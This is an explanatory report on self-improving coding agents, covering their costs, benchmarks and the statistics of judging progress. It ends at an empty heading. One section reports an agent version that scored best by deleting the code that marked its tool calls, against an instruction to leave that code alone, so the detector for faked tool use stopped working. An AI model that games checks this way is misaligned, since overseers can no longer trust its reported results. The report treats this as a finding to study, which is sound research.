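# Implementation hurdles for self-improving AI systems: compute cost, evaluation benchmarks and the reliability of automated code changes

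## How a system that rewrites its own code works

A self-improving coding system is software, built around a language model, that edits its own code, tests the edited version and uses the results to choose which version to build on next. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers in Canada and at the company Sakana AI presented in 2025. Running such a system outside a laboratory is difficult mainly because every new version needs testing, and a test result is only indirect evidence that the version is better.

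### Model and scaffold

The system has two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model is a trained language model, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of internal numbers called weights. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model: the prompts, tools, memory of earlier work and control logic that determines what happens after each answer. The model only produces text, and the scaffold acts on that text, for instance by running a command the model has written and sending the output back to it. A model and a scaffold that can together read, write and run code are called a coding agent.

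A coding agent's test score depends on both its model and its scaffold. To compare models alone, the maintainers of the SWE-bench leaderboard, a public ranking of coding agents, run every model in the same minimal scaffold. Most self-improving systems instead keep the model fixed and vary the scaffold.

The main reason for changing the scaffold rather than the model's weights is the amount of computation that training takes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that could rewrite their own training scripts to produce new models, but leaves this to future work because of the computation required and because it would complicate the experiment. Scaffold changes are also easier to manage. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible changes by depth, from memory and tools through control logic to the model's weights,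 and notes that the effects of deeper changes are harder to trace and reverse. A person can read a new tool line by line and delete it if it causes trouble, but can't do the same with a few million altered weights. A better scaffold can improve a model's results, but the model's own abilities still limit them.

### One round of the loop

At the start, the archive (the stored collection of versions) holds a single agent that people wrote by hand. Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The obvious rule would be to take the version with the highest score every time. Zhang and colleagues instead draw parents at random, with a weight for each version:

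weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The score is the share of benchmark tasks that the version solved, from 0 to 1, and a version's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A version that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 before it has any children. Once it has four working children, its weight drops to 0.1, slightly below the 0.12 of a version with no children that solves 30 per cent. The rule favours good versions but limits how often any one of them is selected, because a mediocre version may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later.

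A language model then diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code, along with the action log, submitted code, tests and test results from a task the parent failed. It returns one proposed improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to propose something that would help on any project, not a remedy for the one failed task. The instruction matters because the diagnosing model receives the benchmark's private tests, which the coding agent never does. Without a restriction like this, knowledge of particular tests could pass into the scaffold and raise the score without any gain in skill.

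The parent then carries out the proposal like any other programming job, except that it edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy is a candidate, a new version that the system has not yet accepted.

A bad edit can leave a candidate unable to run, or able to run but unable to change files and so unable to produce a successor. A validity check catches these failures by confirming that the candidate compiles, starts and can make an edit. The check takes little compute compared with full testing, but it does not measure how well the candidate programs.

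The system measures a candidate's skill by running it on a series of benchmark tasks. Each attempt at a task is called a task run, and the tasks whose results determine which candidates survive are called the selection set. In the last step, as Zhou and colleagues write it, the agent's next configuration is the proposed one, *Ã*, if the candidate is accepted, and the current one, *A*, otherwise. Systems differ in what counts as acceptance. A strict system keeps a candidate only if it scores higher than its parent. A system with an archive can keep every candidate that passes the validity check, along with its score, and favour the stronger ones when it selects parents for later rounds.

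The score used to select a candidate is a poor measure of its quality, because some candidates score highest partly by luck and, over many rounds, the scaffold can become fitted to the particular tasks in the selection set. Researchers therefore need to make the final measurement on a held-out set, meaning tasks that played no part in choosing between candidates. Zhou and colleagues warn that if related tasks are used to construct changes, select candidates and report the final result, a system can appear to make general progress when it has only adapted to its evaluator. They recommend comparing the updated agent with the original on held-out tasks under matched conditions, and reporting what got worse and what the process cost alongside the gains.

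### Why measurement replaced proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an older design that needs no benchmarks. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite is beneficial. Within the assumptions of the proof, it could never accept a harmful change. But nobody knows how to produce such proofs for a practical AI system. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding tools to a coding agent, which ought to help but may not, depending on how the model was trained and on the task. A testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another, and no available theory of language models would let anyone derive the outcome in advance. The practical alternative is to make the change, run the new version and count how many tasks it solves, much as mutations undergo natural selection without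 being checked beforehand.

A benchmark score gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. A proof would cover every situation within its assumptions, whereas a score covers a few dozen or a few hundred tasks at the time of the test. Relying on benchmarks also requires the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state openly, that a system with a higher score on coding tasks is a better programmer and will therefore be better at modifying itself. This is plausible, since editing a scaffold is a programming job, but fixing a fault in somebody else's software is different work from redesigning one's own tools.

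### Two benchmark tasks from the inside

Much of the research relies on two benchmarks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task is based on a real case in which a user reported a fault or requested a feature, and a developer changed the code in response and added or edited tests. Many later studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks with descriptions and tests checked by human annotators.

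One of the original tasks concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that the heading "Other Parameters" was formatted wrongly when a certain setting was on. A coding agent attempting this task receives the report and the Sphinx code as it was before the repair. The average project in the benchmark has about 438,000 lines of code outside its tests, while the average repair by a human developer changes about 33 lines. The agent has to find the right lines and return a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

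The patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in two hidden groups. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they show whether the reported fault is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the repair, and they guard against regressions, changes that break something that used to work. The median task has 51 tests in the second group. In the Sphinx task, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. A test that generated documentation with the setting off exposed the mistake.

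Polyglot tasks are smaller and more self-contained. The project behind Aider, an open-source coding assistant, built the benchmark from exercises on Exercism, a website for learning to program (Aider, 2024). Seven language models attempted all 697 Exercism exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and the project kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved.

Harbor's *aider-polyglot* lists 47 Java exercises in the set, including one called "transpose", which in programming usually means turning rows into columns. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the model receives a description of the exercise and the names of the files to complete. It must keep the existing function names, because the tests use them, and it may use only the language's standard libraries. It returns the completed files, and the exercise counts as solved if they pass the unit tests, which are small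 programs that compare the code's output with the correct output.

On the public Polyglot leaderboard, a model that fails sees the test errors and may try once more. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, which describes an earlier version of the procedure, explains that the second attempt is allowed because the written instructions can be imprecise about what the tests require. Zhang and colleagues allow only one attempt and never show the agent the test results, so their scores are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

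### Three ways to put AI to work on code

In the full form of the loop, an agent edits itself. The same scaffold solves the benchmark tasks and writes its own next version, so a gain in programming skill can, in principle, make later improvements easier to find. Even so, the agent usually cannot edit every part of the system. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, it cannot alter the rules for choosing parents or for maintaining the archive.

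In another arrangement, a fixed program improves other programs. The improver generates variants, measures them and keeps the best, but its own code stays the same. Its products may be coding agents or something else, such as a faster algorithm. Zhou and colleagues put AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering algorithms, in this category because its search changes the programs under study but not the agent doing the searching. A fixed improver can still be very useful, and it is easier to supervise because the part that makes the changes does not itself change.

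Companies also use AI to write code that people then review. This arrangement doesn't require a loop, and a person decides, at least formally, whether to accept a change. In a May post, Aider (2024), a tool project independent of any company, called it unwise, or at best highly inefficient, to let an agent work unsupervised on real code outside a benchmark. Models were far weaker then, but the reason it gave does not depend on the strength of the model. Instructions often turn out to be ambiguous, and a person who is watching can correct the agent before it goes far in the wrong direction.

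An ordinary repair to Django, a widely used framework for building websites, shows what review can add. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break, and suggested changing the symbols that mark the start and end of the permitted pattern. A reviewer of the resulting patch noticed that its tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The contributor then found that the old start symbol already rejected such names, and restored it. The final repair was smaller than the proposal, and the people involved understood why. An automatic loop that only counts passed tests has no step that checks for cases the tests miss.

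### Three hurdles, and what production adds

The cost of testing grows with the number of candidates, the number of tasks and the work in each run. A system that produces 100 candidates and tries each on 50 tasks needs 5,000 task runs, and a single run can involve many model calls as well as installing and testing a large software project. Jimenez and colleagues offered a smaller set of 300 tasks because the full set is expensive even for researchers who want to evaluate a model only once. Testing fewer tasks saves money but makes the scores less certain, because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

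A large budget does not help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Hidden tests can pass a faulty solution or reject a sound one, and the tasks may be unrepresentative. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have clearly written reports and unambiguous solutions, and that experienced engineers could complete around 90 per cent of them in under an hour. Everyday engineering work is less clearly defined. Test gaming is also a bigger problem for a self-improving system than in a one-off evaluation, because hundreds of rounds of selection will reward any change that raises the score without improving the underlying skill.

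Even code that passes a fair test can be unfit for use. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents often wrote working code that a project could not easily adopt as it stood, because it had thin test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. Jimenez and colleagues had already cautioned that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code.

These problems are more serious in production, when the software is in actual use. The evaluation software restores the project to its original state before each benchmark run, so a failed attempt wastes only the money spent on that run. In a live system, a faulty change can corrupt users' records or halt a service before anyone has traced the cause. Customers also do things that no test author foresaw, and other software that the system relies on gets updated. A regression may surface weeks after the change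 that caused it, when several later changes already build on the faulty code and undoing it has become difficult.

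## The Darwin Gödel Machine and the cost of testing every change

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs an estimated $22,000, according to Zhang and colleagues. Most of that pays for task runs, and probably little of it for writing the changes. The money goes largely to the companies that supply the models. Running the code published by Zhang and colleagues requires paid access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Docker, a program that isolates software from the rest of the computer.

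### The starting agent and its 80 candidates

The archive begins with a simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands in a Bash shell, the usual text interface of a Linux computer. The other views and edits files, but it can only show a file in full, and to change one line the model has to rewrite the entire file. The agent receives a single prompt that gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and how to run the project's tests. The model then decides at each step which tool to use. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent basic so that any improvement would be easy to see.

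The system uses three models, none of which changes during the run. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the changes to the scaffold and attempts the SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini attempts the Polyglot tasks, and OpenAI's o1 diagnoses the failures. A run has 80 iterations, each producing one candidate. On SWE-bench, iterations run two at a time, so a two-week run completes 40 pairs at about eight hours per pair.

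The formula for drawing parents favours high scores but lowers an agent's weight with each child that can still edit code. Suppose that an archive contains only these three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 5 | 0.008 | about 3% |
| Agent B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | about 55% |
| Agent C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | about 41% |

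Agent B is the most likely parent even though agent C scores higher, because B has only one working variation, or child, so far. Having many children greatly reduces an agent's weight. An agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks and has ten children has a weight of 0.045, slightly less than a childless agent that solves 20 per cent. The starting agent always keeps a small chance of being chosen, and only an agent with a perfect score becomes ineligible.

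### What a run costs

The cost of a run depends on five quantities:

cost = N × (m + T × r × c)

N is the number of candidates, m the cost of writing one change, T the number of tasks each candidate attempts, r the number of attempts per task, and c the price of one task run. Zhang and colleagues estimate $350 for 60 SWE-bench task runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which puts c at about $5.80. Each candidate attempts each task once, so r is 1. Testing all 80 candidates on 60 tasks would take 4,800 task runs and cost $28,000.

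The Darwin Gödel Machine paper gives no separate figure for m, the cost of writing a change. But writing a change is a single programming job for the same model, so it probably costs about as much as one or two task runs, plus one call to the diagnosing model. That is little compared with the $350 spent on testing, so a cheaper way to write changes would barely reduce the total. More thorough testing would raise it substantially. At the same price per task run, testing every candidate on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $233,000. Testing every candidate three times on each of the 60 tasks, to reduce the effect of chance, would cost $84,000.

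Testing on Polyglot costs far less than on SWE-bench because the exercises are smaller and the model is cheaper. Sixty task runs with o3-mini cost about $5, or 8 cents each, so testing 80 candidates on 60 tasks costs about $400. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still writes the changes, so writing them may well cost more than testing them. A company running such a loop on its own large code base would probably face costs closer to those of SWE-bench, since its agent would also have to search many files and run a large project's tests.

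Zhang and colleagues defend the expense by arguing that companies pay teams of engineers to build competing agents by hand, and that the price of computation keeps falling. Researchers did re-run the system more cheaply in 2026. The comparison with salaries is less convincing, because the $22,000 excludes the work of the people who built the loop, chose the benchmarks and read the logs.

### Testing in stages

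The estimate of $22,000 is below $28,000 because the system does not give every candidate the full set of tests. On SWE-bench, each candidate first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts another 50. A candidate that solves more than 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and is among the top two in the archive then attempts a further 140, for a total of 200. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 per cent threshold by rule of thumb, after seeing how much scores varied in preliminary runs.

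In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 candidates (51.3 per cent) could still edit code. Stopping the other 39 after 10 tasks avoids up to 1,950 task runs, worth about $11,400. The long test adds 140 task runs at a cost of about $820, offsetting part of the saving. These sums assume every task run costs the same, which is only roughly true. Zhang and colleagues report that the stronger agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

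Limiting the tests this way risks overlooking good candidates. The system discards any candidate that cannot edit code, even one that combines a useful idea with a small mistake in its editing tool, and nobody repairs the mistake to test the idea. A weak candidate that can edit code stays in the archive, but its low score makes it unlikely to be chosen as a parent. A candidate that ranks third after 60 tasks is never given the longer test, where it might have ranked first.

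The early threshold is harsher on Polyglot, where a candidate must solve more than 40 per cent of the first 10 tasks, or at least five, to reach the 50-task test. The best agent in the main Polyglot run eventually solved 38 per cent. If the 10 tasks were typical of the benchmark, an agent of that ability would pass the threshold only about one time in three.

The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. According to the task list, all 60 SWE-bench tasks come from two projects, 35 from Django and 25 from Sphinx, although Zhang and colleagues based them on an existing subset designed to represent the whole benchmark. The first 10 are all from Django. Of the next 140 tasks, 118 are from Django and 22 are from Astropy, a library for astronomers. Django therefore accounts for 153 of the 200 tasks, and nine of the benchmark's 12 projects account for none.

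A scaffold could score well on such a set because it suits the way Django organises its code and tests. The 200 tasks don't seem unusually easy, since OpenHands, an open-source coding agent built by people, solved 51.0 per cent of them and 53.0 per cent of the full SWE-bench Verified. But OpenHands wasn't selected for its performance on these tasks, so its result can't show whether the evolved agent would do as well on the nine projects missing from the subset.

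### What the system found

The starting agent solved 20.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 50.0 per cent, about level with OpenHands, which used the same version of Claude. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks of the selection set, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on all 225 exercises.

The starting agent scored almost the same on the small Polyglot set as on the full benchmark, so the 50 tasks in the small set were not easier than the rest. But the best agent gained 24 points on those 50 tasks, which were used to select it, and only 16.5 on the full benchmark, which includes them. Either luck in the selection or adaptation to those tasks could have produced the gap. There is no similar check for SWE-bench, because the tasks behind the 50.0 per cent score were also used to select the agent.

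The changes are ordinary software engineering. One made the agent start again if its finished patch was empty or altered only test files, up to a maximum of three attempts. Another let the editing tool show a chosen range of lines. A third stopped the tool from rewriting whole files and gave it a command that swaps one piece of text for another, but makes no change if the original text is missing or occurs more than once. The version with this command, number 24 in the archive, became the ancestor of many later ones. Further changes had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best.

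Making several attempts at a task costs more than making one, so part of the improvement may come from extra spending on each task. A user who pays for every run would want to know how the agents compare at equal cost.

Zhang and colleagues observed that different implementations of the same feature could perform very differently, which helps explain why so much testing is needed. For example, the aim of finer-grained editing led to more than one design, including a more elaborate tool with separate modes for lines and for smaller pieces of text. A reviewer could not have known from the proposal alone which version to keep.

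### Self-editing and the archive, tested separately

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the system with one part changed at a time. One variant kept the improver fixed, so the starting agent wrote every change, however good the agents it produced became. Another kept no archive and always built on the most recent working version. A greedy variant kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

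| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Candidates able to edit code (SWE-bench) | Estimated cost (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | $22,000 |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given | not given |

Sakana AI's research summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents the experiments as confirmation that the system's ability to modify its own code speeds up its learning. The figures support a more modest version of this claim. The fixed improver raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points without any self-editing, and self-editing added another 11 for an extra $12,000. The same money might have bought less if spent on the fixed improver, whose gains levelled off early.

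The share of candidates able to edit code is more direct evidence that the system became better at changing itself. The full system produced 41 usable candidates out of 80, compared with 26 for the fixed improver, probably because later parents had better editing tools and so made fewer damaging mistakes. The additional usable candidates also increased the cost of testing, because each one was tested on another 50 tasks.

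There is better evidence for Polyglot than for SWE-bench that these differences would hold up in repeated runs. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the 28.0 and 30.0 per cent of the fixed and greedy variants. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs on SWE-bench, where each would have cost another $22,000.

### Versions that can no longer edit code

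A system that edits itself can break its own ability to make further edits, whereas a fixed improver cannot. For example, an agent might rewrite its editing tool and introduce an error that makes every attempt to save a file fail. The new version cannot solve benchmark tasks, and it cannot repair the tool because the repair would require saving a file. This line of development then ends unless something outside the agent intervenes.

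In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the 10-task test catches a broken version for about $58, one-sixth the cost of the 60-task test. The system discards the broken version but keeps its parent in the archive for another attempt, and other lineages continue unaffected. In the main run, 39 of 80 candidates were broken, so the system had to handle such failures routinely.

The variant without an archive also had some protection, because it went back to the latest version that could edit code whenever a candidate lost that ability. Its score still rose only from 20.0 to 23.0 per cent on SWE-bench and did not change on Polyglot. Changes that left the agent able to edit code but made it a worse programmer held it back. Each such version permanently replaced its better parent, and every later change had to start from it.

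An archive also lets the system recover after a change that lowers the score. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops, at iterations 4 and 56, where a version scored below its parent but had descendants that beat all their predecessors. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage at the first drop. Outside a laboratory, this is a reason to keep old versions in working order, because the latest version that runs may be a poor one to return to.

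### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

A scaffold that cost $22,000 to develop is worth more if it still helps after its owner replaces the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by swapping the model in the best SWE-bench agent and comparing it with the starting agent on 200 tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5 per cent and the starting agent 19.0 per cent. With o3-mini, they scored 33.0 and 23.0 per cent.

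The scaffold developed on Polyglot transferred much less well. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 33.3 per cent of the full benchmark, compared with 32.0 per cent for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 36.8 per cent, compared with 35.6. Each gain is about three of the 225 exercises. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as further evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

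The simplest alternative to self-improvement is to use a different model. With o3-mini, 80 iterations of self-improvement raised the agent's Polyglot score to 30.7 per cent, but the unmodified starting agent scored 32.0 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models may make some scaffold engineering less important on current coding benchmarks, but they expect harder work will still need tools, external memory and separate checks on results.

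Tests across benchmarks give stronger evidence of general improvement. The best agent from the SWE-bench run was selected without using any Polyglot tasks, yet it solved 28.9 per cent of them, close to the 30.7 per cent solved by the agent developed on Polyglot. The changes are therefore unlikely to be mainly tricks for Django. The benefit was small in the opposite direction. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing one file, so agents developed on them may gain little from tools for finding and changing code in a large project.

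Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot's Python exercises alone. The resulting agent did slightly better in Python than the one developed on all six languages and somewhat worse in the other five. It still clearly beat the starting agent in those five, so much of its improvement did not depend on Python.

### A higher score without a solution

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a scaffold that would stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up tool use, rather than to improve its coding skill. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result, such as a list of passed tests, as ordinary text without running anything. The search ran for 150 iterations and scored each version on three SWE-bench tasks.

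The scaffold placed a marker in the record whenever the agent used a tool. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a tool call, and the version lost points. One version reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector then had no markers to find, although the model could still invent results. Another version, which made a real attempt to solve the problem, scored only 1.67.

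Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agent, and they found that this kind of test gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on a record that the agent could edit. It would be safer to keep both that record and the scoring code out of the agent's reach.

People had to find the problem, because the version that had disabled the detector had the best score in the archive. In the main coding experiments, Zhang and colleagues read logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorised the private tests. That is reassuring for 80 candidates, but reading every change takes skilled labour, and the work grows with the number of candidates, as testing does.

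### Hyperagents and an editable improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its tools and the steps it follows on a task, but it cannot alter the human-written procedure that diagnoses failures and proposes changes. Later systems changed different parts of this design. Live-SWE-agent modifies its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). At Meta, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made the improvement procedure editable in *Hyperagents* (2026). Jenny Zhang is the first author of both *Hyperagents* and the original Darwin Gödel Machine paper.

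A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which attempts the benchmark tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. At the start, the meta agent gets little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. It can consult earlier versions and their results, and it receives the number of iterations left. The language model, the archive and the staged tests stay fixed.

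The extra freedom brought no advantage on Polyglot. Over five runs of 80 iterations each, the median score rose from 14.0 to 34.0 per cent on the 50-task selection set and from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The original system had reached 38.0 and 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call the gains comparable and note that the new improvement procedure was not designed specifically for coding.

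The benefit appeared in other kinds of work, where skill at the task does not help an agent to edit code. In one test, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. The hyperagents raised the median accuracy on held-out papers from 0 to 71.0 per cent. The starting agent scored 0 because it had failed to give its answers in the required format, which makes the gain look larger than it was. The original Darwin Gödel Machine still had a median of 0 after 100 iterations. It reached 59.0 per cent when the researchers adapted its diagnosis step to the task by hand, and the difference between that score and the hyperagents' was not statistically significant. The editable procedure may therefore save people the work of adapting the system to each new field, but the experiment does not show that it works better than a procedure adapted by hand.

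The meta agents added some ways to keep track of changes to themselves. One wrote a tool that recorded every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. It also kept notes for its successors. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, and version 64 was better balanced. According to another, a later correction had gone too far and reduced accuracy.

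To test whether such additions were useful elsewhere, the researchers moved hyperagents from paper review and robotics to grading mathematical proofs. They froze the meta agents and gave each 50 iterations to improve a task agent. The transferred meta agents produced graders with a median accuracy of 63.0 per cent, while the original, untrained meta agent remained at 0. Moving only the meta agent gave 62.0 per cent, almost as good as moving the whole program, so the advantage lay mainly in the improvement procedure.

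The head start mattered less in a longer run. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing and extended the search to 200 iterations, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61.0 per cent and transferred ones reached 64.0 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues did not let hyperagents change how the system chose parents or tested candidates, for reasons of stability and safety. They tried an editable rule for choosing parents only in a preliminary experiment. Each new version therefore still needs its own series of task runs. A better improvement procedure can reduce total compute by reaching a given score with fewer candidates, as it did in the 50-iteration test, but it does not reduce the compute needed to test each candidate.

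## The Self-Improving Coding Agent and the problem of telling progress from luck

Running an agent on a series of tasks is expensive and gives only an estimate of how good that version is. We can work out how rough this estimate can be for the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), because its developers published the scores of all 16 versions from one run. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports a rise from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Luck could explain several of the steps in that rise, but not the whole of it.

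### The best version so far writes the next one

SICA keeps an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but always uses the version with the best results so far as the parent instead of drawing one at random. The parent itself looks through the archive and decides on one improvement. Every new version attempts all the benchmark tasks. If it does badly, its results stay in the archive as an example of what to avoid.

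The starting agent is more elaborate than the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A main agent splits up each problem and hands the parts to sub-agents for coding, general problem-solving and reasoning. An overseer model checks on the work every 30 seconds and can message or stop an agent that is repeating itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs most of these agents, and o3-mini does the reasoning. SICA is allowed to rewrite any of this code, including the overseer's.

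Fifteen rounds of improvement cost about $7,000. One attempt at a problem cost about $2 on average, so $7,000 would pay for about 3,500 attempts, or a little over 200 per version. Robeyns and colleagues also published a typical log of SICA writing a change, with charges totaling about $6. Testing therefore took nearly all the money, as it probably did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Accuracy, money and time in one number

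To decide which version is best, SICA calculates a utility that combines accuracy, cost and speed:

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are measured per problem. Any cost above $10 counts as $10. SICA stops an attempt after 300 seconds and halves that attempt's utility.

If a new version needs 60 seconds less per task, the time term rises by 0.25 × 60/300, or 0.05. Solving another 10 per cent of the tasks raises the first term by the same amount (0.5 × 0.10). Saving a minute or $2 per task therefore counts as much as 10 points of accuracy. A version that is a minute faster but 8 points less accurate than the others would become the next parent.

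These weights may suit a user who pays for every run and waits for the answer, but they make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit may have lowered the early scores, particularly on long tasks like those in SWE-bench. Much of the initial improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing, which would matter less under the usual SWE-bench conditions.

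### Sixteen versions on 50 tasks

The benchmark set had four parts: 50 SWE-bench tasks, 50 contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench, and two sets of exercises that the researchers had SICA build, one on editing files and one on finding where a program defines a name. Nine of the 16 versions show the pattern:

| Version | SWE-bench | LiveCodeBench | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Main change |
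|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | $1.91 | 130 s | starting agent |
| 3 | 22% | 64% | $1.84 | 127 s | better choice of editing method |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | $2.70 | 148 s | simpler tests for an editing tool |
| 8 | 27% | 64% | $2.03 | 129 s | shorter output after edits |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | $2.03 | 126 s | tool for finding definitions |
| 12 | 44% | 64% | $1.58 | 104 s | text search added to that tool |
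| 13 | 27% | 61% | $1.66 | 113 s | less context shown around edits |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | $2.20 | 117 s | tool reads only relevant code |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | $1.70 | 115 s | not described |

Some of the changes are more plausible causes of the score gains than others. The SWE-bench score rose by 20 points when version 9 introduced a tool for finding definitions, which should help an agent locate a fault in a large project. But the score also rose by 16 points at version 4, whose main change was to simplify the tests for one of SICA's own tools to make the code easier to maintain. It is hard to see how that could help an agent repair faults in other people's software.

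Version 14 had the top SWE-bench score but may not have had the highest utility. If the four benchmarks are weighted equally and the timeout penalty is left out, version 12 has a utility of about 0.670 and version 14 about 0.657, because version 12 was cheaper and faster. A seven-point change in SWE-bench score due to luck would shift either figure by about 0.009, so the order of the two is uncertain.

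### What luck can explain

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For an agent that solves a share *p* of such tasks and attempts *n* of them, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If *p* is 50 per cent and *n* is 50, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it beside every benchmark score. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so version 9's score of 47 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 33 to 61 per cent.

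The difference between two versions' scores includes the error in both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 10 points when both versions score near 50 per cent. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, because luck alone produces one that large less than one time in 20.

| Comparison | Change in score | Standard error of the difference | Ratio |
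|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 to 9 | +30 points | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Version 3 to 4 | +16 points | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Version 9 to 13 | −20 points | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| Version 13 to 14 | +26 points | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| Version 9 to 14 | +6 points | 10.0 | 0.6 |

Luck is not a reasonable explanation for the rise from 17 to 47 per cent. The difference is 3.4 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, and most of the later versions scored about as well. The rise from 47 to 53 per cent could easily be luck, and so could the jump at version 4.

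The fall to 27 per cent and the recovery to 53 are harder to judge. A jump of 26 points would happen by chance in about one in 170 comparisons. But the run contains 15 steps between versions, and the chance that at least one of them would be that large is closer to one in 12. Picking out the largest step after seeing all the results makes it look more convincing than it is.

These calculations also depend on each version having attempted 50 tasks once. A score of 53 per cent would be 26.5 tasks out of 50, which Robeyns and colleagues do not explain, so the number of attempts may be different.

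### How many tasks each version needs

The same reasoning shows how many tasks a test needs in order to detect a given improvement. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To detect a real improvement 80 per cent of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The true difference, *d*, therefore has to be 2.8 times its standard error. Near a 50 per cent success rate, with different tasks for each version, this gives:

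*n* = 2.8² × 0.5 / *d*² = 3.92 / *d*²

Detecting a 10-point improvement takes about 390 tasks for each version, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9,800. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of tasks needed. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation so that researchers can choose a sample size before they start.

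SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, enough to detect a difference of about 9 points between two versions of an agent. Even the original SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks, can only detect differences of about 4 points or more. With SICA's 50 tasks, a new version would have to be 28 points better than the old one for the improvement to be detectable, and with the 60 tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine gives most of its working candidates, about 26 points better. A single change to a scaffold rarely helps that much. Testing one version on 9,800 tasks would cost about $57,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $5.80 per task.

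### Why the top score is too high

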